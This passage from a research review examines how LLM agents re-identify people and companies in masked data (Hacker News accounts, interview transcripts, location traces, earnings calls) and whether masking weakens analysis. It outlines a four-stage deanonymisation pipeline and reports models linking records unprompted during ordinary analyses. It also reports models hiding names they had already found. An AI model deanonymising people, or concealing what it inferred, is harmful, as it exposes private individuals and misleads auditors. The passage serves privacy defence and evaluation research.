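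A month later, Lermen and colleagues worked from the same transcripts. Of the 125 that Anthropic had released from scientists, they attacked only the 33 in which the speaker discussed past research. They judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, and in the other 22 cases the agent refused or gave no name. The attack therefore succeeded on 27% of the transcripts attacked and 7% of those released. Some accounts report the result as 9 of 33 and others, including the team's own online summary, as 9 of 125. Li's six identifications are 25% of the transcripts attacked and 5% of those released.

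Both counts rely on human judgement, because nobody outside Anthropic could confirm who the speakers were. To measure accuracy properly, researchers needed cases with known answers.

### Finding one account among 89,000

Lermen and colleagues found such cases on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where some users link to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from these users' accounts and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. Their method has four stages:

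- Extract. A model summarises each user's posts as a short biography.
- Search. A program converts every biography into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, and finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
- Reason. One model picks the likeliest of the 100 or gives up, and a stronger one checks the choice.
- Calibrate. The stronger model states its confidence, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold.

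The threshold matters because an attacker who always names somebody will often be wrong. Lermen and colleagues therefore fixed the precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct, and measured how many of the 987 people each method could match at that precision. This is the recognition rate, which they call recall.

| Method | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
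| Comparing listed attributes, as in the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

A random guess here would be right about once in 89,000 tries. Reasoning helps most where errors are least acceptable. Many programmers have similar biographies, and a model that compares two of them closely can distinguish a real match from a coincidence.

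The results also roughly match the bits argument's prediction. When the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, the attacker needed about 6.5 more bits, and the recognition rate at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%, or about two percentage points for each doubling of the pool. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues split each film fan's Reddit posts into two accounts and tried to rejoin them using only opinions about films. They succeeded for 3% of users who had discussed one film in both accounts and for 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

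Some of this success could be recall from training, since the models have probably read Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues doubt that recall explains all of it, because the models did better when they had more time to reason. They also concede that people who openly link their accounts are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

### Identifying people by accident

In these attacks, someone told the model to find a match. A researcher who masks data before giving it to a model hopes the model will concentrate on the analysis instead. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether models identify people even when nobody asks them to.

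The InferLink benchmark gives a model two ten-row tables of invented people, one of them anonymised. Exactly one person appears in both. In one example, the user asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In other versions, the user asks the model to find anyone who appears in both tables, or to find a named customer in the anonymised one. Because the people are invented, the model cannot identify them by recalling its training data.

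| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| A particular named customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

During an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 matched the correct rows across the two tables in 77% of cases without being asked to identify anyone. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time, because there are 100 ways to pair a row in one table with a row in the other.

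However, the ordinary tasks did encourage models to match customers across the two tables. Ko and colleagues kept only scenarios that required both tables, and comparing reviews with spending gives a model good reason to look for customers who appear in both. Matching them was not strictly necessary, since GPT-5 completed the ordinary tasks nearly as well while doing it much less often. But a model working on a single masked table would have less reason to try.

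A system prompt that warned against linking people to records reduced the rate in ordinary analyses to 7% or less for all three models. But it also lowered Claude's score for completing the task from 0.99 to 0.45 when the user asked for a named customer.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the classic attacks using general-purpose agents. Given two imprecise film ratings and 1,000 Netflix subscribers to choose from, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79% of the time. Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm, which was designed for this task, succeeded 56–60% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, so the advantage depends on the model. Given 40 AOL search histories chosen for their revealing detail, an agent with web access named ten people whose identities Ko and colleagues confirmed from public records.

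### Interviews with known answers

*AGENTDOXX* by Wen and Li combines the advantages of the earlier studies, because its texts read like real interviews and Wen and Li know who each one describes. They began with people who had invited questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, where users give their identity and link to their own pages. One model extracted facts from those pages, and another wrote an interview in which the person answers eight questions about using AI at work. The second model had to imply the names of employers and publications instead of stating them. About half of the extracted facts appear in the interviews, either stated or implied.

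Wen and Li then asked eleven model configurations with web search, and four without it, to name the speaker of each of the 822 interviews. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how long it may reason. The configurations with search could run up to ten searches, and Wen and Li removed results from r/IAmA so that none could find the original post.

The five best configurations named the speaker in 47.0–48.3% of interviews. They included GPT-5.6 Terra, two versions of Gemini, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. There was no list of candidates to choose from, so someone guessing without reading the interview would almost never be right. Wen and Li accepted names spelled similarly to the true one, which may have let in a few wrong answers, but not enough to change the results much.

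#### How much came from memory

Three open-weight models identified 15–28% without search. This is the most important result for anyone masking data for an analyst, because analysts often have no web access. The fourth model in that test, the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, identified only 2.8%.

The search records show that Kimi K3 identified some people from memory even when it could search the web. In 22.4% of the interviews, it typed the correct name into a query before any search result had shown it, so it was checking a guess. In another 19.1%, the name appeared in the results first. When Wen and Li took the search tool away, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people it had guessed and 25% of those it had found by searching. Blocking the web would therefore leave roughly half of such a model's identifications in place.

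The agents' success still depended heavily on search. Once the speaker's name appeared in a search result, the agents named the right person 91% of the time. Most failures occurred because the search never returned the right page.

The models' confidence ratings also helped distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. Among the six strongest configurations with search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high confidence. Someone auditing a mask could therefore learn a lot from a model's confidence ratings, though some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were badly calibrated at the "high" level.

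#### What the defences achieved

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the interviews. They chose interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so the starting rate of 75% can't be compared with the 47–48% for the full set. The averages cover twelve configurations, one of them without search.

| Defence | Average identified | Identified by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
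| Masking named entities | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking named entities, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Deleting phrases that a specially trained model flags | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 7.0% |

Masking named entities is the standard method. A program called Presidio finds and masks names, places, dates and similar items. It changed less than half a percent of the text, and at least one configuration could still name the speaker in 85% of the interviews. The speakers were identifiable from ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time, which contain few names for a program to find.

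False details worked better. Wen and Li had a model replace each identifying fact with a plausible false one of the same type, and no configuration then identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some of the stronger models noticed that the false details didn't fit the rest of the transcript, assumed they were transcription errors, and named the right person anyway. False details also make the text untrue, which rules them out for most research.

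Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to learn which phrases had given people away. It deleted about six times as much text as Presidio and protected people much better, because it targeted what attackers had used.

Telling the models to protect privacy seems the most effective defence in the table, but it mainly changed what they wrote. In more than a third of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly under this instruction, yet it retrieved the speaker's name in 62% of interviews. Models that withheld the name often still described the person's job, employer and field.

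Having a model withhold a name it has worked out still has some value for privacy, but very little for blind judging, because the model already knows who the subject is. Christian and Mazor's instructions to ignore race and gender likewise left their models far from blind. A model's failure to name a subject is also weak evidence that a mask works if anything could have led the model to withhold the name. Weaker models often ignored the instruction to withhold names, and Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with it than without it.

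### Rewriting the text around each person

Tailoring the mask to the person produced better results. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system tested on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which an agent had already identified the speakers. Tianshi Li, a co-author, also made the first attack on those interviews and co-wrote *AGENTDOXX*.

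In AURA, a model with web access first reads the interview and lists what might identify the speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age, location and occupation. Another model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer anything on the list, and AURA marks the passages that changed as risky. Finally, AURA returns to the original text, writes several replacements for the risky passages only, and chooses the version that reveals least, breaking ties by how much useful content each version keeps.

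Li and colleagues compared it with other methods by giving the results to three agents with web search. To measure what each method preserved, they drew up 4,758 pairs of facts and checked how many a model could still recover. Each pair combined a fact about the speaker's background with something the speaker said.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
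|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Repeated rewriting, eight standard attributes | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, list tailored to each interview | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Knowing what to replace mattered more for privacy than the method of replacement. AURA protected people about as well as repeated rewriting when both used the same eight attributes. The large improvement came from the tailored list, which matches what Krčo and colleagues found when they varied the list given to a rewriting program.

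The last row shows differential privacy, which replaces words at random under a mathematical limit on how much each new word reveals about the old one. At its strictest setting, nobody was identifiable, but nothing useful remained. At its loosest setting, it kept 59% of the pairs, and the agents identified between four and ten people. AURA kept more of the pairs, and the agents identified fewer people.

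AURA is the best evidence that careful masking can resist an agent with web search. Six or seven identifications out of 53 is still too many to promise anonymity, but an agent had already identified the speakers in these interviews. The result may not hold for newer models. On Wen and Li's 143 unmasked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of speakers with search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Li and colleagues recommend testing any release against several attackers.

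### From coordinates to a name

Numbers are harder to recognise than prose, as the stock test showed, but some can be matched directly to public records. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested this with the kind of location data that commercial brokers collect from phones. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of movements around each person's real home and workplace, adding random errors and false leisure stops.

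A team of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 received only the coordinates and times. They worked out where each phone was at night and during working hours, and converted both locations to addresses. They then checked a national register for the number of homes in each building, since a detached house narrows the search far more than a block of flats. Finally, they looked for residents in directories, on company websites and on social media, and stopped if the evidence was too weak.

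The agents named 19 people and were right about 18, or 42% of all participants. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. Thees and colleagues had searched for each participant by hand and concluded that only 25 could be identified from public sources, and the agents found 72% of those. In a similar 2007 study, which they cite, the researcher named only about 5% of drivers from two weeks of GPS data, mainly because the maps and phone directories of the time were poor.

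The model relied little on recall from training, since it is unlikely to have memorized who lives at a particular Swiss address. The coordinates contained the identifying information, which the model matched to names in public records. Without web access, the same trace would probably have stayed anonymous. Real traces might be easier to identify because they include real leisure stops, or harder because they contain more errors.

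### Do the subjects have to be well known?

One objection is that most of these people were easy to find. Wen and Li's subjects had publicised themselves on Reddit and had web pages about their work. Lermen and colleagues' programmers had linked their accounts to their CVs. Scientists publish papers under their own names. An ordinary office worker leaves far fewer traces for a model to memorise or an agent to find.

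The evidence partly supports this claim. When Wen and Li ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, identifications of only 43 people, or 3.4%, passed their checks, and the success rate was higher among scientists than among the general workforce. They used a weaker model and required the same name to come up in at least three of four runs, so the true figure may be higher, but is unlikely to approach 48%. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations chosen because they contained personal details, and it identified one person, a member of their own research group.

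How easily a person can be identified seems to depend less on fame than on whether public records link their name to the kind of detail that the masked text contains. In *AGENTDOXX*, the average configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's institution and research topic point to one person, whereas many actors share the credits for the same film. Part of the difference may also come from the interviews, because those with actors included only about a quarter of the available facts, compared with 44% for journalists.

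Thees and colleagues' participants are a better guide to ordinary people, since nobody selected them for being visible online. Some appeared in public registers, while searches found no trace of others. The agents still named 18 of the 43, more often those listed in a residential register. Such a listing makes little information public, but it links a name to an address, which can help identify someone from coordinates alone.

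The objection is therefore reassuring for private individuals whose details appear in few public records, but much less so for someone masking data for an analyst. Such data is usually about large companies, well-studied genes or published experiments, and thousands of documents name these alongside the details the analyst needs to see.

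## The case that effective masking removes the evidence too

The details that reveal a company's identity are often the ones an analyst needs to judge it. A third view is that a subject's identity and the size of its numbers are part of what the data means, so a mask strong enough to hide the subject also makes the judgement worse.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The news suggests deeper trouble if the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may suggest good cost control if the company is a very profitable technology firm that is reorganising. With the name and number masked, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and a model can't tell from that sentence whether the news is good or bad.

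Their study, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, tries to measure this cost separately from the bias that masking removes.

### What a masked score should predict

Suppose a model reads a document twice, once in full and once masked. Each time it gives a score for some future event, such as a cut in the company's credit rating. Call the raw score *R* and the masked score *A*, and rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Wu and colleagues write the relationship as

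*A* = ρ*R* + *u*

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and *u* is the part of the masked score that doesn't move with the raw one. They then assume that the masked score contains nothing useful about the outcome that the raw score lacks, which makes *u* pure noise.

If one standard deviation of *R* goes with a change of β in the outcome, one standard deviation of *A* should go with a change of only ρβ. The masked score should also explain only ρ² as much of the variation in outcomes, or 81% as much if ρ is 0.9. It should tell someone who already has the raw score nothing more about outcomes, because the only other thing it contains is *u*.

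This last prediction makes the assumption testable. If company names distract a model, as Glasserman and Lin concluded from the headlines they studied, the masked score should contain information that the raw score lacks, and it should still help when an analyst uses both.

### Credit ratings after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,488 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. They had GPT-4o-mini use each call to estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within twelve months. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the model's October 2023 knowledge cutoff, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. If masking made the predictions worse, the cause could not be that it kept the model from recalling the outcomes.

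The first mask used the language-processing program spaCy to replace names, places, dates and figures with labels. The second followed the entity neutering procedure, with at most three rounds of masking and paraphrasing. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of calls after the first mask and in 9% after the second.

The raw score predicted downgrades best. Among companies in the same industry and quarter, after adjusting for size, debt and profitability, a raw score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of a downgrade 6.1 percentage points higher, compared with 4.7 points for the spaCy version and 4.9 for the neutered one. When Wu and colleagues used the raw score and a masked score together, the raw score kept its weight and the masked score's weight was indistinguishable from zero. The names did not seem to distract the model, at least in this task.

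However, the two masks did about equal damage, although one hid far more companies than the other. This counts against the strictest version of the view, because if hiding a company's identity made judgements worse, they should have been clearly worse for the neutered calls than for the spaCy-masked ones. Most of the damage probably came from deletions that both masks made.

To find out which deletions mattered, Wu and colleagues ran the spaCy mask again and kept one category of detail each time:

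| Details left in the call | Rise in downgrade chance per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 6.1 points |
| Numbers and dates only | 5.8 |
| Names of people and organisations, and nationalities, only | 5.8 |
| Other items, such as products and laws, only | 5.1 |
| Places only | 4.9 |
| None | 4.7 |

Keeping either the numbers or the names recovered about four-fifths of the loss, so the information they give the model must overlap. They may help more than other details partly because they are more common. The average call has 325 numerical details and 197 names, but only 31 places and 18 other items.

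One compromise is to hide the names and keep the figures. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) does something similar with stock analysts' reports. It masks the company and the target price and keeps the other forecasts and the valuation ratios. The target price is masked because it would reveal the answer. But exact figures are quasi-identifiers, so a model that has memorised a company's quarterly revenue can identify the company without its name.

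### Looking for memory in earlier calls

Wu and colleagues also tested directly for look-ahead bias, using calls from the year before the cutoff. If a model had memorized which companies S&P downgraded, its scores should predict downgrades better for those calls than for later ones. Instead, the estimated advantage was slightly negative for the raw score and both masked scores, and never statistically significant.

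Some of the twelve-month outcomes for the earlier calls fell after the cutoff, so the model couldn't have remembered all of them. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with downgrades in the next three months and again found no sign of memory. But the test isn't very sensitive. Judging by the standard errors their figures imply, memory could have strengthened the raw score's link with downgrades by around 40% without the test detecting it.

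The comparison also assumes that scores and outcomes are related in the same way in both periods. This assumption failed when Wu and colleagues used the tone of the calls to predict share returns. Tone predicted returns significantly worse before the cutoff than after it, which memory can't explain, so they treated the test as uninformative for returns. The main result doesn't depend on the comparison because it uses only the later calls.

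### Lost evidence and changed readings

A mask could worsen a model's judgement by removing evidence or by changing how the model reads the evidence that remains. To distinguish these effects, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess each call on ten factors from S&P's own method, such as liquidity and competitive position. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it.

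In the first effect, called evidence displacement, the model either no longer finds evidence for a factor or cites a different passage. Masking cut the number of supported assessments by only about 4%, but it changed many of the quotations. For competitive position, the model cited the same passage in only 34% of cases after the spaCy mask and 30% after neutering.

The second effect is interpretive distortion, in which the model cites the same passage but draws a different conclusion from it. Overall, masking made the model more pessimistic. After the spaCy mask, its risk scores for debt, liquidity and financial policy rose by three to four percentage points on average.

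To divide the loss between the two effects, Wu and colleagues averaged the ten factor scores for each call and measured how much of the variation in downgrades this average explained. They then introduced the effects one at a time, first swapping in the new evidence while keeping the old readings, then the reverse. The size of each effect depends on which is introduced first, so they averaged over both orders. Displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion for about 59%, and the split was almost the same for both masks.

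The split is less reliable than its consistency suggests. The loss being divided is small, since the share of variation explained fell only from about 22.6% to 21.8%. The method also relies on a program to decide whether two quotations are the same passage. Neutering paraphrases the text, so the program may have counted some reworded passages as new evidence. Still, the result helps explain why it isn't enough to check that the important sentences survive masking, because the model may be unable to interpret them afterward, as with the sentence about layoffs.

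### The anonymization gap

The average loss doesn't show which documents a mask has damaged most. Wu and colleagues propose a measure for this, the anonymization gap, which needs no data on outcomes:

1. Have the model score every document in full and again after masking.
2. Rescale both sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets.
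4. For each document, divide the masked score by ρ, subtract the raw score and ignore the sign, so that Gap = |*A*/ρ − *R*|.

Dividing by ρ corrects for the weakening that affects every document. For example, suppose ρ is 0.9 and a document has a raw score of 0.5 and a masked score of 1.35. Dividing 1.35 by 0.9 gives 1.5, so the gap from the raw score is 1.

In their model, the masked score's slope among documents with a gap of *g* is β/[ρ(1 + *g*²)]. A larger gap adds noise to the masked score without adding any connection to the outcome. The slope among documents with a gap of 1 should therefore be half the slope among those with no gap. The data are consistent with at least the direction of this prediction. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the masked score's link with downgrades was 37% weaker for the spaCy mask and 24% weaker for neutering.

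The gap is useful for finding documents to check by hand, but it relies on the raw score being correct. Researchers most want to mask documents from before the cutoff, and for those the raw score may reflect the model's memory of what happened next. A large gap could then mean that the mask worked.

### How far the result carries

The loss varies a lot by task. Masking weakened the link with downgrades by 20% or more, but weakened the link between the tone of an earnings call and the share price reaction by only about 6%. For news headlines, the figure was under 2%. Judging whether a headline is positive probably takes less background knowledge than judging whether a company can pay its debts.

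The loss also varies by model. In the downgrade task, the spaCy mask reduced the slope from its raw-score value by about 16% for GPT-4o, 23% for GPT-4o-mini and 34% for o3-mini, a model built for reasoning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The loss might be larger for newer models, because they have more information about each company to draw on when its name is visible, or smaller, because they can infer the missing context from the remaining text.

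### When the difference may be bias

Supporters of masking can reasonably reply that a masked score may differ from the raw one, or predict less well, only because masking removed look-ahead bias. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), which estimates risks to the financial system from news about eight banks, found that its masked and unmasked estimates differed by 12–14%. The difference could reflect lost evidence, removed bias or both, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

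There is also some direct evidence that such bias exists. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text collected up to that year, and had the models rate about 61,000 sets of company headlines. Ratings from the previous year's model, whose training text ended before the headlines were published, were associated with a difference in next-day returns of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per standard deviation. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 33.0.

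Yan and colleagues also put both sets of ratings into one regression and found that the later model's ratings added 26.4 basis points per standard deviation to what the earlier ones predicted. They call this the look-ahead premium. Some of it may come from averaging out errors, since a second rating of a headline can help even if neither model has information about the future. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that a raw score's advantage comes entirely from evidence in the text.

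Wu and colleagues' main test is persuasive because it uses data from after the model's training cutoff, and only such data can show whether masking hurts performance by removing evidence or by preventing the model from recalling the outcome.

Even with later data, the downgrade test can't separate information lost from the call from the loss of what the model already knew about the company. GPT-4o-mini couldn't have memorized a 2024 downgrade, but it could have learned from earlier news that a retailer was in trouble. Hiding the retailer's name keeps the model from using that background. Wu and colleagues count this as lost information, and an investor would probably agree. But someone who masks data so that a model judges only what it is given wants to remove this knowledge.

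### Waiting for later data

Those who think masking removes too much evidence would rather leave the data intact and deal with the model's memory in another way. The most direct method, which Wu and colleagues used for their main test, is to use only events from after the model's cutoff.

This method requires a long wait and leaves a small sample. The calls cover only 14 months of economic history. The last of the twelve-month outcomes came in December 2025, more than two years after the cutoff. By then, newer models had later cutoffs that would rule out some or all of the same calls. The method also can't show how a strategy would have performed in the 2008 financial crisis.

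Later data may not remove all look-ahead bias either. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) argues that look-ahead information can still be of some use in predicting returns after the cutoff.

### Training only on text from before a date

Another option is to train a model only on text older than the articles it will analyze. For an article from 2015, training text from before 2015 wouldn't include the result, so the article's names and numbers can stay unmasked.

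The main drawback of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date is that they are less capable. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with 4 billion parameters for each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size with no date limit. On a set of difficult school science questions, the 2024 version scored 35.1% and Gemma scored 54.9%. Both models are also far smaller than those most researchers would want to use as analysts.

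The loss matters less for simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues built portfolios from the models' readings of news from 2014 to 2020, and the dated models did about as well as versions trained on the whole period. That may be because interpreting stock news takes little reasoning, or because training on later text helped less here than in Yan and colleagues' test.

Each new date also requires more training. Yan and colleagues' twelve models have only 1.3 billion parameters each, but each took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train, or about 24,000 hours in total. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 2024 version scored 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

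The examples that teach a model to follow instructions must also be free of later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents, restricting it to words from the document and simple connecting words. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series of dated models going back to 1999. It acknowledges that the date limits reduce performance and recommends the models as a baseline for measuring look-ahead bias in other models.

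A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still learn about later events from a search tool. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) therefore also trains models with cutoff dates for the search step. It notes that writing labelled test questions for every year is expensive.

Using an ordinary model and correcting its answers afterwards would be cheaper. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) subtracts an estimate of what the model remembers about a company, with a larger correction for well-known companies such as Apple than for obscure ones. But it warns that a correction can also remove legitimate reasoning based on what the model knows about a brand. Masking has the same problem when it removes useful evidence from the text.

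### Testing before the answer exists

In a live test, models forecast a result before anyone knows it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate 16 American economic indicators, such as inflation and unemployment, every hour until the official figures came out. The best model, GPT-5, did about as well overall as the consensus of professional economists.

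Live testing suits models with web access, because they can look up results published after their training cutoff. When Zhao and colleagues let an agent keep estimating for five days after the official figure came out, its estimates moved straight to that figure.

Live tests produce results slowly. Six months of testing produced hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but they covered only five months of economic data, and a thousand hourly forecasts of the same inflation figure are not independent tests. Researchers also can't repeat the experiment later with a newer model, because its training data may include the outcomes. A live test prevents the model from recalling the outcome, but because the names stay in, the model can still favour a familiar subject.

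### Preregistering for the next model

Masking also gives researchers more choices. Someone who tries several masks and prompts, and reports only the combination that gives a striking result, can produce a false finding even if the model remembers nothing. This is a form of p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired answer.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, publishes the plan with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released. The researcher can't tune prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the plan is published.

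Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. One asked what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (essentially none), and the other asked how often people ate less on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination gave a false result on one model, that result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In their own preregistered run, six of seven false results disappeared.

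The diet figure looks better than it is. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day at least 53 times in 100, which random guessing would do about 31% of the time. Many of these false results were therefore probably due to chance, and about 69% of chance results would disappear on a second try anyway. The protocol still gives useful protection, much as collecting a fresh sample would.

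A researcher would have waited only 14.5 days on average with models from four companies eligible. The bigger drawback is that the researcher loses control over which model does the analysis, although the plan can set minimum standards.

But preregistration doesn't prevent recall. On old data it may make recall more likely, because the next model will usually have a later cutoff and may have been trained on more text about what happened. To avoid both problems, a researcher has to preregister the analysis and use outcomes from after the new model's cutoff, which could take much longer than two weeks to arrive.

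## Whether a dataset reveals its subject after the names are removed

Supporters and critics of masking disagree first about how recognisable a dataset remains once the names are removed. That depends on the type of data. For example, a masked news story often reveals which company it is about, while a masked price history seems not to.

The evidence is stronger for company news than for genes and ordinary tables. For company news, researchers have asked models to identify the masked company and counted the correct answers. For genes and ordinary tables, they have mostly measured whether a model can still answer questions once the names are removed, and a model that gets such a question wrong may still have recognised the data.

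### What masked news gives away

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether models can predict share prices from news about companies in the S&P 500. They used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each company and trading day, a program put together a document with up to six news items and a short description of the company and the market. It then masked the document as follows:

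| In the original | In the masked document |
|---|---|
| Company names, tickers and aliases | "the company" |
| Names of people | "an executive" or "a person" |
| Dates, years and fiscal periods | "recently" or "the latest quarter" |
| Share prices and percentage price moves | Removed |
| Earnings, revenue and the company's own forecasts | Kept |

The program also turned the numbers in the description into words. A price move between one and two times the stock's typical daily move became "moderate", followed by the multiple. This hides the exact percentage, which a reader might otherwise match to a particular stock and day.

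A second program, written without the masking rules, searched the results for leaks and found leftover names, tickers or dates in less than half a percent of the documents. The mask therefore removed names almost perfectly.

Dehkordi and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice test. For each of 400 masked documents from July to September 2025, the models chose between the true company and three others from the same sector and size group. The commercial models chose correctly in 62–74% of cases, against a matched baseline of 28%. Laya, an open-weight model, chose correctly in 32%.

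Dehkordi and colleagues mention clues in the news itself, such as drug approvals, store counts and the range of a company's forecast, any of which can point to a single company. They kept the financial figures on purpose because the news is about them.

### Why the wrong candidates matter

The 25% chance rate for four candidates would have been the wrong comparison. Every document in the test concerns a company that had news that day. If a researcher draws the other three candidates at random, some will have had little or no news, and a guesser can do well without reading the document by choosing the company most in the news.

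Dehkordi and colleagues found that this strategy was right 36% of the time in their original design. A model that knows which companies usually make headlines could use much the same shortcut, and its score would look like recognition. They therefore reran the test with wrong candidates that had about as much news as the right one. The strategy then scored 28%, which they used as the baseline.

The choice of baseline hardly affects the result for the commercial models, but it changes the result for Laya. With 400 documents, Laya's 32% is more than three standard errors above a baseline of 25%, which would look like clear evidence that it recognised some of the companies. It is less than two standard errors above a baseline of 28%, so that difference may be luck. Laya and the commercial models read the same documents, so the same mask can hide a company from one model and not from another.

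Choosing correctly among four companies is still easier than naming one unprompted. If a model either identifies the company or guesses at the baseline rate, the commercial models identified it in about 47–64% of cases. Even that estimate may be too high, because sectors are broad. If a story is about a hospital chain and the other three candidates make drugs or medical devices, a reader can choose correctly just by knowing what each company does.

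Other tests suggest that the multiple-choice format isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini no candidates, and it could still name most of the companies from their earnings calls after an ordinary mask. It could name only a few after entity neutering, which also rewords the text. Dehkordi and colleagues' mask replaced or removed terms but left the rest of the wording unchanged, so their result doesn't show that a more thorough mask would fail.

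#### Remembering the story or knowing the company

A model could identify the company in a masked news story in two ways. The story itself may have been in its training data, or the training data may have included enough about the company for the model to work out which company an unseen story is about. The test can't distinguish between the two, because the commercial models came out in October 2026, more than a year after the stories in the test, and their makers haven't disclosed the training data.

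Dehkordi and colleagues have preregistered a test that could separate the two. They will run the same multiple-choice exercise on news published after the models' release, covering at least three months and including the earnings season of January and February 2027. If the recognition rate falls close to the baseline, the models were mostly remembering stories. If it stays high, general knowledge of the companies is enough to identify them. In that case, using later data would keep a model from recalling the outcome but wouldn't hide the company.

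### Economic figures, firms and dates

Economic data can reveal its date as well as its subject. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a model for specific past economic and financial values. It recalled exact values from before its knowledge cutoff, including share prices, stock index levels and the dates of *Wall Street Journal* headlines, but they observed no recall of later values. The model was GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, according to CXO Advisory's *Unforgettable*, a summary for investors.

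Lopez-Lira and colleagues then tried the two usual remedies. The model still recalled later values when told to respect a historical boundary. Masking also failed, because the model could reconstruct the firms and dates from very little context.

Identifying the firm or date behind masked data and recalling what happened there are separate abilities. Masking can block only the identification. If it fails, the model can use everything it has stored about that firm and date, including facts that appear nowhere in the masked text.

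Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that a test for memory can show only the minimum a model has memorized, because the model may have memorized more than its answers show. If an outcome was in the training data, an accurate forecast of it could come from skill or memory, and the forecast alone can't show which. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes these results as a reason to measure the bias instead of trying to remove it.

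This claim is broader than the one Dehkordi and colleagues make. GPT-4o recalled these values because they are widely published, often in sentences that give the name, date and number together. A little context may be enough to identify the subject of headlines and well-known indicators, but not of every column of figures.

### Genes without their names

Zhang and Li (2026) report the most careful experiment on scientific data in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They studied a benchmark in which AI agents receive data from published studies of single cells and answer multiple-choice questions about the findings. One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. An agent should answer it by comparing how active each gene is in different cells.

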